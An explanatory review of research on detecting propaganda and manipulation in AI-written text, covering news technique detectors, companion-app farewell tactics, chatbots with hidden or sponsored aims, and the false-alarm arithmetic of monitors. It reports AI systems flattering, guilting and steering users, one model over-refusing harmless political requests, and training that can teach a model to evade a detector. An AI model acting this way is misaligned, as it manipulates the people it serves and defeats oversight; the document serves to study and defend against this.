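The researchers dropped the "doubt" technique from the rest of the study. Flag-waving has the best F1 on human news but only moderate agreement on Llama's articles, so a good score for a technique on human news doesn't reliably predict how well a detector will handle that technique in machine-written text.

Even the better figures need caution, because two raters can find the same number of appeals to fear in an article while marking different sentences. The measure also puts every count of four or more in one category, so it can't show whether the detector overcounts in articles full of techniques. The detector found an average of 24.1 techniques per article in Llama's propaganda.

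The researchers also write that their detector can "reliably catch 68%" of the annotated instances in the 2019 corpus. The five remaining techniques make up almost exactly that share of the instances, so the figure seems to describe how much of the corpus those techniques cover, not the detector's recall.

### How machine-written propaganda differs

The researchers excluded the doubt technique and compared the models' propaganda with human-written propaganda from QProp. The table shows how often each model used each technique relative to people.

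| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | More | More | More |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | More | More | More |
| Flag-waving | About 3 times as often | More | More |
| Appeal to fear | About 4 times as often | No clear difference | About twice as often |
| Name calling | About as often | About a third as often | About half as often |

The models used more emotional and patriotic language than people did, and two of the three insulted their targets less. But the prompt asked for passion, urgency and an extreme view, so the comparison can't show how models write propaganda when the prompt doesn't specify a style. The counts are per article, so differences in article length could also affect them.

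In ordinary advice, by contrast, Poungpeth and colleagues found that people answering questions on Reddit appealed to negative emotions more often than language models did, while the models relied more on logic. Much of the emotional language in the models' propaganda is therefore probably there because they were asked to write propaganda.

Other differences between model and human writing are less specific to propaganda. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that models wrote longer and more complex messages than human persuaders, with more conviction and less hedging.

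The propaganda comparison suggests that emotional language may explain why machine-written propaganda persuades people, but it didn't test this on readers. Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent link between the number of manipulative cues and success in changing minds.

### False alarms

The errors described in *When Agents Persuade* show what the technique detectors had learned:

- Name calling: the detector flagged a report that football fans had called a goalkeeper "useless".
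- Loaded language: it flagged a statement that raw sugar prices were "languishing" at multi-year lows.
- Appeal to fear: it flagged a report that, after an earthquake in Anchorage, many people were wondering how soon a major one would hit the west coast.
- Flag-waving: it flagged a message from someone praying for "our state" after an earthquake.
- Doubt: it mostly flagged questions.

In each case the detector flagged wording that often accompanies a technique. The goalkeeper error comes partly from the training labels. Annotators of the 2019 corpus marked quoted speech too, so a better classifier trained on the same labels might still flag it. The other errors are harder to defend, because "languishing" is a standard word in market reports and the earthquake story describes a real danger.

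Such errors could also distort the comparison between models and people. Llama and Mistral appeared to use more flag-waving than human journalists, even in neutral articles. If the models wrote "our community" more often, the detector would mislabel those phrases as flag-waving.

The researchers give examples of false alarms but no false-alarm rate for each technique. The neutral Llama articles wrongly flagged as propaganda contained slightly more detected techniques than the others, averaging 2.6 against 2.2. For Mistral the difference was not statistically significant, so the number of techniques doesn't fully explain the document detector's mistakes.

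### Training a model to write less propaganda

The same researchers tried to stop models from writing propaganda. Telling GPT-4o not to produce propagandistic material had almost no effect, as the detector still flagged 99% of its articles. They therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on pairs of articles about the same thesis, one propagandistic and one neutral. One article in each pair came from QProp, and Llama wrote the other.

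They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). They tested each method on 250 new theses, using the original propaganda prompt, which they had left out of the training data.

| Method | What the training does | Articles flagged | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Nothing | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | Makes the neutral article more likely relative to the propagandistic one | 28% | 5.3 |
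| SFT | Teaches the model to imitate the neutral articles only | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | Teaches imitation of the neutral article and penalises the propagandistic one in the same step | 10% | 1.8 |

All three methods greatly reduced what the detectors found. The document detector flagged twice as many articles after DPO as after SFT, but the other detectors found slightly fewer techniques. This is another sign that the document detector relies on more than those techniques.

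However, the researchers used the same document detector to determine which QProp articles counted as propaganda when they built the training pairs and to score the fine-tuned models. Llama could therefore have learned to avoid the cues the detector relies on most while still writing propaganda with different wording.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a similar danger. Training with a lie detector's labels can make a model more honest, but it can also teach the model to deceive in ways the detector misses. According to the paper, such training is safest when the detector is accurate and the model is strictly limited in how far it can move from an honest starting point.

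Llama could have been trained harder to evade detection. The researchers used the detector to help choose the training examples, but they did not reward Llama for each draft that escaped a flag. They also had two blinded annotators judge 50 articles from the ORPO model. One labelled 49 of them as free of propaganda, and the other labelled all 50 that way.

This is good evidence that ORPO did more than hide the detector's cues. If the model were still writing propaganda in three-quarters of its articles, the annotators would have to have missed nearly all of it. But they found one case in only 50 articles, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

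The check is weaker evidence about subtle propaganda. These annotators helped define what the detector learned, so they may miss the same propaganda it does. They would also struggle to notice omitted facts. In a stronger test, new annotators would receive the relevant facts and judge whether each article had left out anything important. The test would also cover DPO and SFT, and check that the fine-tuned models could still write a legitimate opinion piece.

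### Other machine-written persuasion

In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of texts. They had four language models write about 65,000 persuasive texts in six languages, based on human-written news, diplomats' posts and, in English, arguments from the ChangeMyView forum. They then prompted four models, without labelled examples, to judge whether texts were persuasive.

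In English, F1 averaged almost 10% higher on texts that the models wrote freely from a short summary than on the human originals. The researchers suggest that models asked to persuade overuse obvious cues, which is consistent with the high technique counts in Llama's propaganda. Detection scores generally fall when a model rewords persuasive text to make the persuasion less obvious, although ordinary paraphrasing makes little difference.

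The absolute scores are less impressive than they look, because half the texts in each test were persuasive and a program that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.667. The four models scored between 0.62 and 0.67 on the human arguments from ChangeMyView. People wrote all the unpersuasive texts, so the experiment could not measure false alarms on neutral machine-written text.

Machine-written examples could at least make rare techniques easier to study. In *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025) had three language models attack 972 press releases from US government agencies and laboratories, using each of the 23 techniques on the SemEval-2023 list. This produced 134,136 texts, with 5,832 for each technique, even those that rarely occur in news.

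The labels come from the prompts, so some may be wrong. GPT-4 and Gemma 2 also tended to use words about care and protection, while Llama 3.1 tended to use words about loyalty, so a detector trained on one model's attacks could learn that model's vocabulary along with the technique.

### Propaganda outside the laboratory

*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) covers 673,127 posts on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to act on their own. Two of the three researchers had built the news-trained detectors, but for this study the team instead prompted GPT-4o mini to decide whether each post was political and whether it was propaganda.

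The model agreed with two experts on the propaganda label (kappa 0.64 and 0.67) about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.66). It labelled 1% of all posts, and 42% of political posts, as political propaganda. The 1% figure is sensitive to missed cases. The model labelled 6.3% of posts as propaganda of any kind, and if it missed propaganda in 5% of the rest, those missed cases would make up another 4.7% of all posts. Some of the supposed agents may also have been people.

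Newer models vary widely in how often they write propaganda when asked. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models for social media posts supporting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns. The share of responses that repeated the claim or made it more harmful ranged from 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for Ministral 14B. Haiku's low share partly reflects general caution, since it fully complied with only 70% of requests for posts about harmless political facts.

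GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the claims in 44.5% of its responses but never made them more harmful. Posts like these could be hard for a technique detector to catch, because a false claim in plain words may contain no loaded language or appeal to fear, so finding it requires checking whether it is true.

Real campaigns also have features that the lists of techniques leave out. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,646 French articles from 84 websites in a pro-Russian campaign with articles from the mainstream French press. The campaign's articles were vaguer, more subjective and more negative. On average, 11% of their sentences contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the mainstream articles.

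The two collections differ in both purpose and authorship, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of using a language model. But the campaign's operators accidentally published parts of their prompts, which Icard and colleagues found on 50 of the websites. One article ended with a checklist of ten instructions, which included condemning the French president, presenting Vladimir Putin positively and not mentioning other media. The last instruction may help explain the shortage of quotations. The checklist is also direct evidence of intent, which a detector usually can't get from an article.

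Stories from DC Weekly would allow a fairer comparison between human-written and machine-written propaganda. Wack and colleagues could often match a rewritten story to its original, which had the same facts and quotations, so running one detector on both versions would show what the rewriting added.

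## Which technique labels fit an assistant's replies?

Some labels developed for news apply fairly directly to an assistant's advice: false dilemmas, exaggeration, minimisation, and appeals to fear, authority and popularity. The news lists have no labels for flattery, guilt, feigned need or attempts to stop a user from leaving. Newer schemes cover these techniques, but a label alone is rarely enough to tell whether a reply is manipulative. Chatbots also change people's opinions largely by making many factual claims, which need no special wording.

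### The six news families in advice to one person

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to move her savings from a bank account into an investment fund. Each invented reply below fits one family of techniques on the SemEval-2023 list.

| Family | Invented reply | Label | When the reply could be fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Your bank's adviser only cares about commission. | Casting doubt | Hardly ever, though a plain warning about commission could be |
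| Justification | If you stay in cash, inflation will eat your retirement. | Appeal to fear | Inflation is well above her interest rate |
| Distraction | (She asked about fees.) What matters is starting early. | Red herring | The reply goes on to give the fees |
| Simplification | Either you invest now or you work until you're 75. | False dilemma | She really has no other option |
| Call | The time to act is now. | Appeal to time | A tax deadline falls this week |
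| Manipulative wording | The exit charge is tiny. | Minimisation | The charge is 2 on savings of 10,000 |

Attacks on reputation need a target. Many requests for advice don't involve an opponent, but an assistant can still attack a rival product, a human adviser or a relative who disagrees with it. Flag-waving appeals to a group identity, so it would be out of place in most answers about savings, but an assistant could tell a nurse that nurses look after their own and should choose the nurses' fund.

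Distraction may be easier to judge in a conversation than in the news. If an assistant makes a straw man of the user's view, a reader can compare the reply with the user's message.

Appeals to authority and popularity are common in ordinary advice. An assistant that cites the tax office for a savings limit may only be helping the user check the figure.

The same words can be sound advice to one user and pressure on another. "This could be serious. See a doctor today" fits both the "appeal to fear" and "appeal to time" labels. It is good advice for someone with chest pain that spreads to the arm, but hard to defend for someone with a mild cold, especially if the assistant then recommends a clinic that pays for referrals. A detector that processes only the reply would treat both cases alike. Training an assistant to avoid being flagged could also make it too reassuring, which is more dangerous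 than urging a doctor's visit when the user has chest pain.

### Flattery, guilt and hidden aims

A news article addresses many readers at once, so the technique lists for news have no labels for tactics that depend on a relationship with one person. For example, an assistant can praise the user's judgement, make her feel guilty for hesitating, or pretend to need her. The closest label for the last of these is appeal to pity, which the 2025 Slavic competition added to its list.

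*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) presents PUPPET, a taxonomy that sorts 17 tactics of chatbot manipulation into three groups. Emotional tactics include flattery, guilt and shame. Social tactics include authority, bandwagon and flag-waving, which in this taxonomy can appeal to a single user's values. Tactics that act on attention include defaults, scarcity and gaslighting (making users doubt their own perceptions).

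The researchers had 1,035 people in the US and UK discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. In four of six conditions, they gave the model a hidden aim and randomly chosen tactics. Two of these conditions had harmful aims, such as making the user more dependent on AI, and the other two had benign ones. The model drew on the same list of tactics for both kinds of aim, so a label such as "flattery" can't tell us whether the aim was harmful or benign.

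A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that participants moved towards the harmful belief. Shen and colleagues then tested whether scores from prompts used in earlier work on manipulation and persuasion could predict how far each person's belief moved. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the change. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

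Shen and colleagues stress that these prompts may still be good at finding manipulative language. The outcome was also noisy. It counted movement in either direction on a 100-point slider, and the median change was close to zero. But when GPT-4o received the whole conversation and the person's starting rating, its predictions correlated at 0.46 with the actual change. The starting rating may explain part of that, because people near the end of a scale can move much further one way than the other.

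### Keeping a user from leaving

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and many earn more when users stay longer. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp collected 200 replies to a user's goodbye from each of six such apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot before saying goodbye.

Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics. They then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of the replies below. The third column gives each tactic's share of the manipulative replies from the apps. The shares total more than 100%, so some replies must have had more than one label.

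| Tactic | Example from the experiment | Share in the apps | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds |
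| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | Not tested |
| None (control) | "Goodbye and take care." | | 16 seconds |

The abstract reports manipulation in 37% of 1,200 real farewells, but GPT-4o wrote the users' messages. The 37% also leaves out Flourish, a wellness app that gave no manipulative replies. The other apps gave 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000, so the rate across all 1,200 was 31%. Among those apps, rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so some replies may reflect a character's script more than the company's design.

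Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed longer, but enjoyment did not. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing, and in about three-quarters the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

The study excluded general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, so its rates are weak evidence about them. The most effective line also has honest uses. For example, an assistant might write "before you go" and then warn the user not to take two medicines together.

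### When an explanation counts as persuasion

A very broad scheme has the opposite problem. The audit by Poungpeth and colleagues found a technique in nearly every reply across 6,000 simulated conversations. The conversations combined 40 questions from Reddit, 15 styles of user response, five models and two prompts, one of which told the model to be persuasive.

Logical appeal was most common in replies to questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, appearing in 82% of them. The labelling prompt includes a worked example in which this label is applied to an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings. If the label covers any reasoned explanation, it will appear in most good answers.

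The prompt allowed zero to three techniques per reply, but all three of its worked examples contained at least one. Precision was 58.3%, even though the researchers counted a label as correct if either of two experts had used it.

The labels are more useful for comparing groups of replies than for judging a single reply. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health and 19.6% of replies overall. When the researchers told models to persuade, framing became 18 percentage points more common and prompting users to reflect fell to 3.7% of replies. A developer could track changes like these between versions of a model without deciding whether each reply was manipulative.

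### Steering by faint praise

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* makes such a comparison within each conversation. Its 2,012 participants chose an e-book using a search page or a chatbot, and the researchers randomly selected one book in five to be "sponsored". Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The 35.1% figure is the average of these scores, not the share of people who identified the bias.

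| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same instructions, but users see a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

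The researchers labelled each book description using a set of 11 strategies. Six promote a book: enthusiastic language, social proof, personalisation, unverifiable praise, false praise, and presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality. Five disparage it: caveats, flat description, unfavourable comparison, unverifiable criticism, and false criticism.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, models given plain instructions to persuade used enthusiastic language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. But caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them best predicted what people chose. The paper cautions that these are associations, since the models chose their own strategies.

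A flat description is not suspicious by itself, and none of the news labels fits it. It becomes evidence of steering when the model describes sponsored books warmly and the rest flatly. When the model was told to hide its intent, the difference in how often it described the two groups flatly fell from 42 percentage points to 8, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as chance would predict.

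### Agreement on the chatbot labels

| Scheme | What two people labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| PUPPET, 17 tactics | 98 turns | Alpha 0.47 |
| Farewell replies, 6 tactics | 200 replies from each app | Alpha 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Spontaneous persuasion, 40 techniques | 53 replies | Kappa 0.60 averaged over techniques, 0.85 pooled |
| Shopping, 11 strategies | 75 book descriptions | Kappa 0.87 averaged over strategies |

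The two schemes made for a single setting have the highest annotator agreement. Their annotators, like those for PersuasionForGood, did not have to mark spans of text and had helped develop the categories.

PUPPET's tactics overlap more. Its example of a default is "Most people just go with the premium option", which would also fit the bandwagon label. In the shopping study, flat description had the lowest agreement (kappa 0.67), although it was one of the two best predictors of people's choices.

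Models can apply a narrow scheme well. Three language models labelled the whole shopping corpus, and the researchers accepted a label only when all three agreed. The accepted labels reached a macro F1 of 0.90 against labels that both human annotators agreed on. The models were given each book's rating and original description, which they needed to recognise false praise.

### Persuasion by factual claims

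Even a perfect technique detector might miss much of what makes chatbots persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for political positions with 76,977 people in the UK. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Models told to reframe the issue in moral terms moved opinions less than either.

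Prompts that produced more checkable claims were more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.76. The 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the correlation alone is weak evidence.

A later experiment gives stronger support. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters who had practised against it. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and was 4.1 points more persuasive. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12 claims and its advantage disappeared.

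The limit in the debate experiment changed more than the number of claims. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes of persuasion one at a time from conversations in which AI argued against conspiracy theories. The persuasive effect remained when they told people about the AI's aim, presented the exchange as a debate or halved the length of the replies. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. Halving the replies may have mattered less than the debate experiment's limit because that limit cut messages by about 80%.

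Researchers don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. People may weigh each claim, they may be more likely to come across the one argument that convinces them, or they may assume that a long list means a strong case. Persuading people who weigh the claims would be rational persuasion, while persuading them by the number of claims is closer to manipulation. The text could be identical in both cases, so labels based on its wording couldn't distinguish them.

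The claims can also be false. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, prompting one version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the debate experiments, the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up.

Facts matter less for some outcomes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, compared eight strategies for getting people to sign real petitions. Giving information about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised signatures by 23.7 points. In the shopping study, the language about sponsored books was less analytical than the language about other books. Labels for emotional pressure or requests for commitment may therefore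 be more useful when an assistant is trying to get someone to act.

Developers can at least count claims. GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found 2.01 claims per chatbot message, nearly three times the rate the 2025 study found with the same persuasion prompt, probably because the 2026 study used a newer model. But a careful answer to a medical question also contains many claims, so a monitor would have to check whether the claims are true and whether the assistant has left out contrary facts.

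### One reply under five schemes

Suppose a user is choosing between two budgeting apps and says she will decide tomorrow. The assistant, which has instructions to promote LedgerPlus, sends this reply.

> Before you go, one more thing. Most people in your position choose LedgerPlus, and it saves its users 340 a year. You're clearly careful with money, so it would suit you. Penny Jar is a basic budgeting app, and some people outgrow it.

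The table gives one plausible labelling, applying the shopping strategies to apps instead of books.

| Part of the reply | News list | PUPPET | Farewell tactics | Spontaneous persuasion | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before you go, one more thing | None | None | Fear of missing out | None | None |
| Most people choose LedgerPlus | Appeal to popularity | Bandwagon or default | None | Social proof | Social proof |
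| It saves its users 340 a year | None | None | None | Evidence-based persuasion | False praise, if product data contradict it |
| You're clearly careful with money | None | Flattery | None | Complimenting | Personalisation |
| Penny Jar is a basic budgeting app | None | None | None | None | Flat description |
| Some people outgrow it | Possibly doubt | None | None | Possibly framing | Caveat |

No part of the reply has a label in all five schemes. A detector built on the news list would mainly flag the appeal to popularity and would miss the flattery and the flat description of Penny Jar as basic. The shopping scheme covers the most of the reply, but its labels would be just as correct if Penny Jar were basic and the assistant had no instructions to promote anything.

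A developer could test whether the assistant's instructions shape how it describes the two apps by repeating the question many times with instructions to promote Penny Jar instead of LedgerPlus. If the caveats and flat descriptions then moved from Penny Jar to LedgerPlus, they would be due to the instructions rather than the quality of the apps.

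## How often would such a detector be right about an assistant?

Most of such a detector's flags would probably be wrong if the assistant rarely used the techniques. Of the news sentences flagged by the classifier that Da San Martino and colleagues built in 2019, about 60% contained a propaganda technique. If the classifier had the same error rates on an assistant that used a technique in one sentence out of a hundred, only about 5% of its flags would be correct. The figure could be even lower, because detectors usually make more mistakes on text that differs from their training data.

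### What changes between news and an assistant's replies

Researchers call such a difference domain shift. The most obvious part is wording. A detector trained on news learns to recognise appeals to fear from sentences like Marsh's warning about enemy ships. An assistant told to sell an investment fund might write, "People who wait usually wish they hadn't." This plays on the fear of regret, but it contains no enemy, threat or alarming word for the detector to recognise.

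The base rate, the share of text that really contains a technique, also changes. In the 2019 test articles, 24% of sentences contained one. Piskorski and colleagues found techniques in 46% of sentences from Polish parliamentary debates, 50% from Bulgarian ones and 59% from Russian Telegram posts, though their list of techniques was longer. The rate is probably far lower for an assistant that mostly explains spreadsheets and recipes.

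Finally, the same label can mean something different in an assistant's answer than in news. In news, "repetition" marks an attempt to persuade, but an assistant may repeat its main advice at the end of a long answer so that the user can find it. A detector that flags every repeated message would not help find manipulation in such answers, however accurately it found the repeats.

### Training on one kind of text and testing on another

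Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents*, trained classifiers on news, tweets or political speeches and tested them on the other kinds of text. The table shows the results for a simple classifier, logistic regression, trained on news articles.

| Test text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other news articles from the same collection | Not given | Not given | 93 |
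| Single sentences from other news articles | 56 | 69 | 62 |
| Whole speeches | 51 | 89 | 65 |
| Tweets | 57 | 45 | 51 |
| Single sentences from speeches | 48 | 56 | 52 |

About half of each test set counts as propaganda, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 50 and an F1 of 67. The classifier scored below 67 on every kind of text except the kind it was trained on. On sentences from speeches, its flags were right slightly less often than random flags would be.

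The team also built a neural network that learns to rank one text as more propagandistic than another. After training on news articles, it reached an F1 of 65 on tweets and 64 on sentences from speeches. But its precision was only 53 on the tweets and 49 on the speech sentences, so most of the improvement came from flagging more text.

Differences in labelling explain part of these losses. Wang and colleagues labelled speeches by Joseph Goebbels and Donald Trump as propaganda and speeches by Winston Churchill and Barack Obama as not propaganda. Their propaganda tweets came from a Russian influence campaign in 2016, and the ordinary ones were a random sample from June 2009. Like outlet labels, these labels can be wrong for individual sentences, since not everything Goebbels said was propaganda and Churchill used it too.

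*Spotting Persuasion* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems with advertisements. A classifier trained on SemEval-2023 news articles had an F1 of 0.55 and an accuracy of 59% on 165 sentences from Facebook advertisements for the 2022 Australian election. About 56% of the sentences were persuasive, so always answering "persuasive" would have been nearly as accurate. Training the same kind of classifier on only 493 sentences from the advertisements raised F1 to 0.82 and accuracy to 82%. The advertisements and news articles had different annotation schemes, so the second classifier learned the advertisements' labelling standard as well as their wording.

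The experiment with the largest reported drop in performance is weak evidence about how well classifiers carry over to unfamiliar outlets. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier using only an article's text scored an F1 of 88.5 on a random selection of articles and 0 on unfamiliar outlets. About 79% of the test articles were propaganda, so flagging all of them would also score 88.5. The classifier apparently flagged everything in the first test and nothing in the second. A version that also used genre, topic and counts of persuasion techniques scored 88.4 on unfamiliar outlets, but its accuracy was no better than flagging everything.

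### A detector tested on a chatbot's replies

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a detector on conversations between people and a chatbot. The detector is a language model, Llama 3.3, with a prompt that defines five manipulative patterns: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in a topic the user never raised, and encouraging something harmful. The researchers chose Llama 3.3 from nine models because it did best on a trial set, with 85% precision and 93% recall.

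In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with GPT-4o. Each person received 28 replies, and the researchers had told GPT-4o to use one of the patterns in ten of them. On average, the detector flagged 8.7 of those ten and 4.4 of the other 18, so recall was 87% but precision was only 66%. Part of the drop in precision is to be expected, because the detector was the best of nine models on a small trial set, and its score there was probably a little high by luck.

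Poonsiriwong and colleagues caution that some of the extra flags may be right, because GPT-4o could have used a pattern without being told to. Their check suggests that this was rare. The two lead authors each judged 150 replies without knowing which ones GPT-4o had been told to write with a pattern. Each found a pattern in only two of the 99 replies written without that instruction. The detector flagged about a quarter of replies of this kind, so most of its extra flags were probably wrong.

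### Why rare techniques produce mostly false alarms

The 2019 classifier's false-alarm rate follows from its published precision (60.4%), its recall (61.6%) and the share of test sentences that contained a technique (23.9%). For every 1,000 news sentences:

1. 239 contain a technique, and the classifier flags 61.6% of them, or 147.
2. These 147 make up 60.4% of all its flags, so it makes 244 flags in total, and 97 of them are wrong.
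3. The other 761 sentences are clean, so the false-alarm rate is 97/761, or 12.7%.

Now suppose that only 10 of an assistant's 1,000 sentences contain a technique and the error rates stay the same. The classifier would flag about 6 of those 10, along with about 126 (12.7%) of the 990 clean sentences. Only about 5% of its flags (6 of 132) would be right.

The general formula, where *b* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, is:

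precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The table applies it to the 2019 classifier, to a hypothetical better one with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and to the AI Watchdog detector. The AI Watchdog figures are for whole replies instead of sentences.

| Base rate | 2019 classifier | Better classifier | AI Watchdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 60% | 83% | 53% |
| 10% | 35% | 64% | 28% |
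| 1% | 5% | 14% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

At a base rate of 1%, even the better classifier would be wrong about six out of seven flags. For half its flags to be right, it would have to flag no more than about 0.8% of clean sentences, roughly a sixteenth of the rate at which the 2019 classifier flagged them.

The 1% base rate is an assumption, and the real rate depends on which techniques the labels cover. An estimate of 1% might be reasonable for guilt or false urgency in an ordinary assistant's replies, but it would be far too low if the labels included logical appeal, which Poungpeth and colleagues found in most replies. With labels that broad, a detector's precision can look good because honest explanations count as correct flags.

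False alarms also add up over a reply. If they occurred independently in each sentence, the 2019 classifier would flag at least one sentence in 74% of ten-sentence replies that contain no technique, and the better classifier would in 40%. In practice, they probably cluster in certain replies, which would lower these figures, but many users would still see warnings on honest advice.

### Can the total be right when most flags are wrong?

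In principle, a developer can still estimate how often an assistant uses the techniques. The share of sentences that a detector flags consists of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Solving for the base rate gives:

*b* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, the 2019 classifier flags 13.2% of the assistant's sentences. The estimate is (13.2 − 12.7) / (61.6 − 12.7) = 0.5 / 48.9, or about 1%. This estimate is correct even though 19 out of 20 flags are wrong.

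This estimate works only if the developer knows the detector's error rates on the assistant's own text. If the false-alarm rate on that text were 12% instead of 12.7%, the same flags would give an estimated base rate of 2.4%. If the developer assumed 14%, the estimate would be about −1.7%, which is impossible.

To estimate a base rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, the developer would need to know the detector's false-alarm rate to within about a quarter of a point. At the usual 95% confidence level, people would have to check about 70,000 clean sentences to measure it that precisely. If they instead counted the techniques themselves in a random sample, about 1,500 sentences would be enough to estimate the base rate to within the same half point. When the detector is weak and the technique is rare, counting by hand takes less work than using the detector.

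The correction is more useful for comparing two versions of an assistant. Suppose the classifier flags 13.2% of sentences from the old version and 15.6% from the new one. If the error rates are the same for both, the base rate has risen by 2.4 / 48.9, or about 5 percentage points. A wrong estimate of the false-alarm rate hardly affects this result. But if the new version simply writes more emphatically, the false-alarm rate may have risen instead. People would need to check some flags from both versions to find out.

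### A test on real replies

All these calculations depend on error rates that nobody can take from a news corpus. To measure them, a developer needs replies that two people have labelled independently:

1. Draw replies at random from real conversations, with the users' consent, and keep the earlier messages. Replies written to a script would give the wrong base rate.
2. Have two trained people label each reply without seeing the detector's flags or each other's labels.
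3. Publish how far they agree on each technique, then have a third person help settle the differences.
4. Run the detector and count its correct flags, false alarms and misses for each technique.

Before scoring a detector, researchers need to check how well human labellers agree with each other. For the DISARM interface, two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from a manipulative chatbot and agreed only moderately, with kappas from 0.35 to 0.49. A language model they tried as a detector barely agreed with them, with kappas from 0.01 to 0.11. The two coders for AI Watchdog had a kappa of 0.78 for whether a pattern was present, but they had only five categories. GPT-4o was also told to make some of the patterns quite obvious, for example by claiming a memory or physical sensation without hedging.

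Overall agreement can also obscure how hard one technique is to recognise. In the AI Watchdog check, both coders recognised all 12 replies that encouraged something harmful. Of the eight replies meant to slip in an unrequested topic, one coder put five in the intended category and the other seven.

Measuring a detector's precision takes much less work than measuring its recall. People can estimate its precision on a technique to within about 10 percentage points by checking 100 randomly chosen flags. If the technique occurs in one sentence in a thousand, they would have to read about 96,000 sentences to find enough true examples to estimate recall that closely.

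Developers could get more examples of a rare technique by telling an assistant to use it and having people check the replies. They should report recall on these replies separately, because techniques used on request may be easier to spot.

An outside auditor usually has no access to real conversations. De Freitas and colleagues collected replies from companion apps by opening a new account or conversation each time, so that the app's memory of earlier chats would not affect its replies. Auditors can test an assistant the same way, although simulated users give only a rough estimate of the base rate of manipulation.

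### What accurate flags can do

The DISARM experiment shows how much flags might help if detection were solved. After their pilot failed, Smith and colleagues used what they call an oracle design instead of a detector. Their chatbot, adapted from the one Shen and colleagues built for PUPPET, was instructed to pursue a harmful hidden aim. Before each reply, it wrote a plan naming at most one tactic and one hidden incentive. The interface took the labels for its flags from that plan, which an outside monitor would not have.

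The 250 people who talked to the chatbot without flags moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale. The 238 who saw the flags moved 3.3 points, which is 78% less. The difference of about 12 points has a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 16, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

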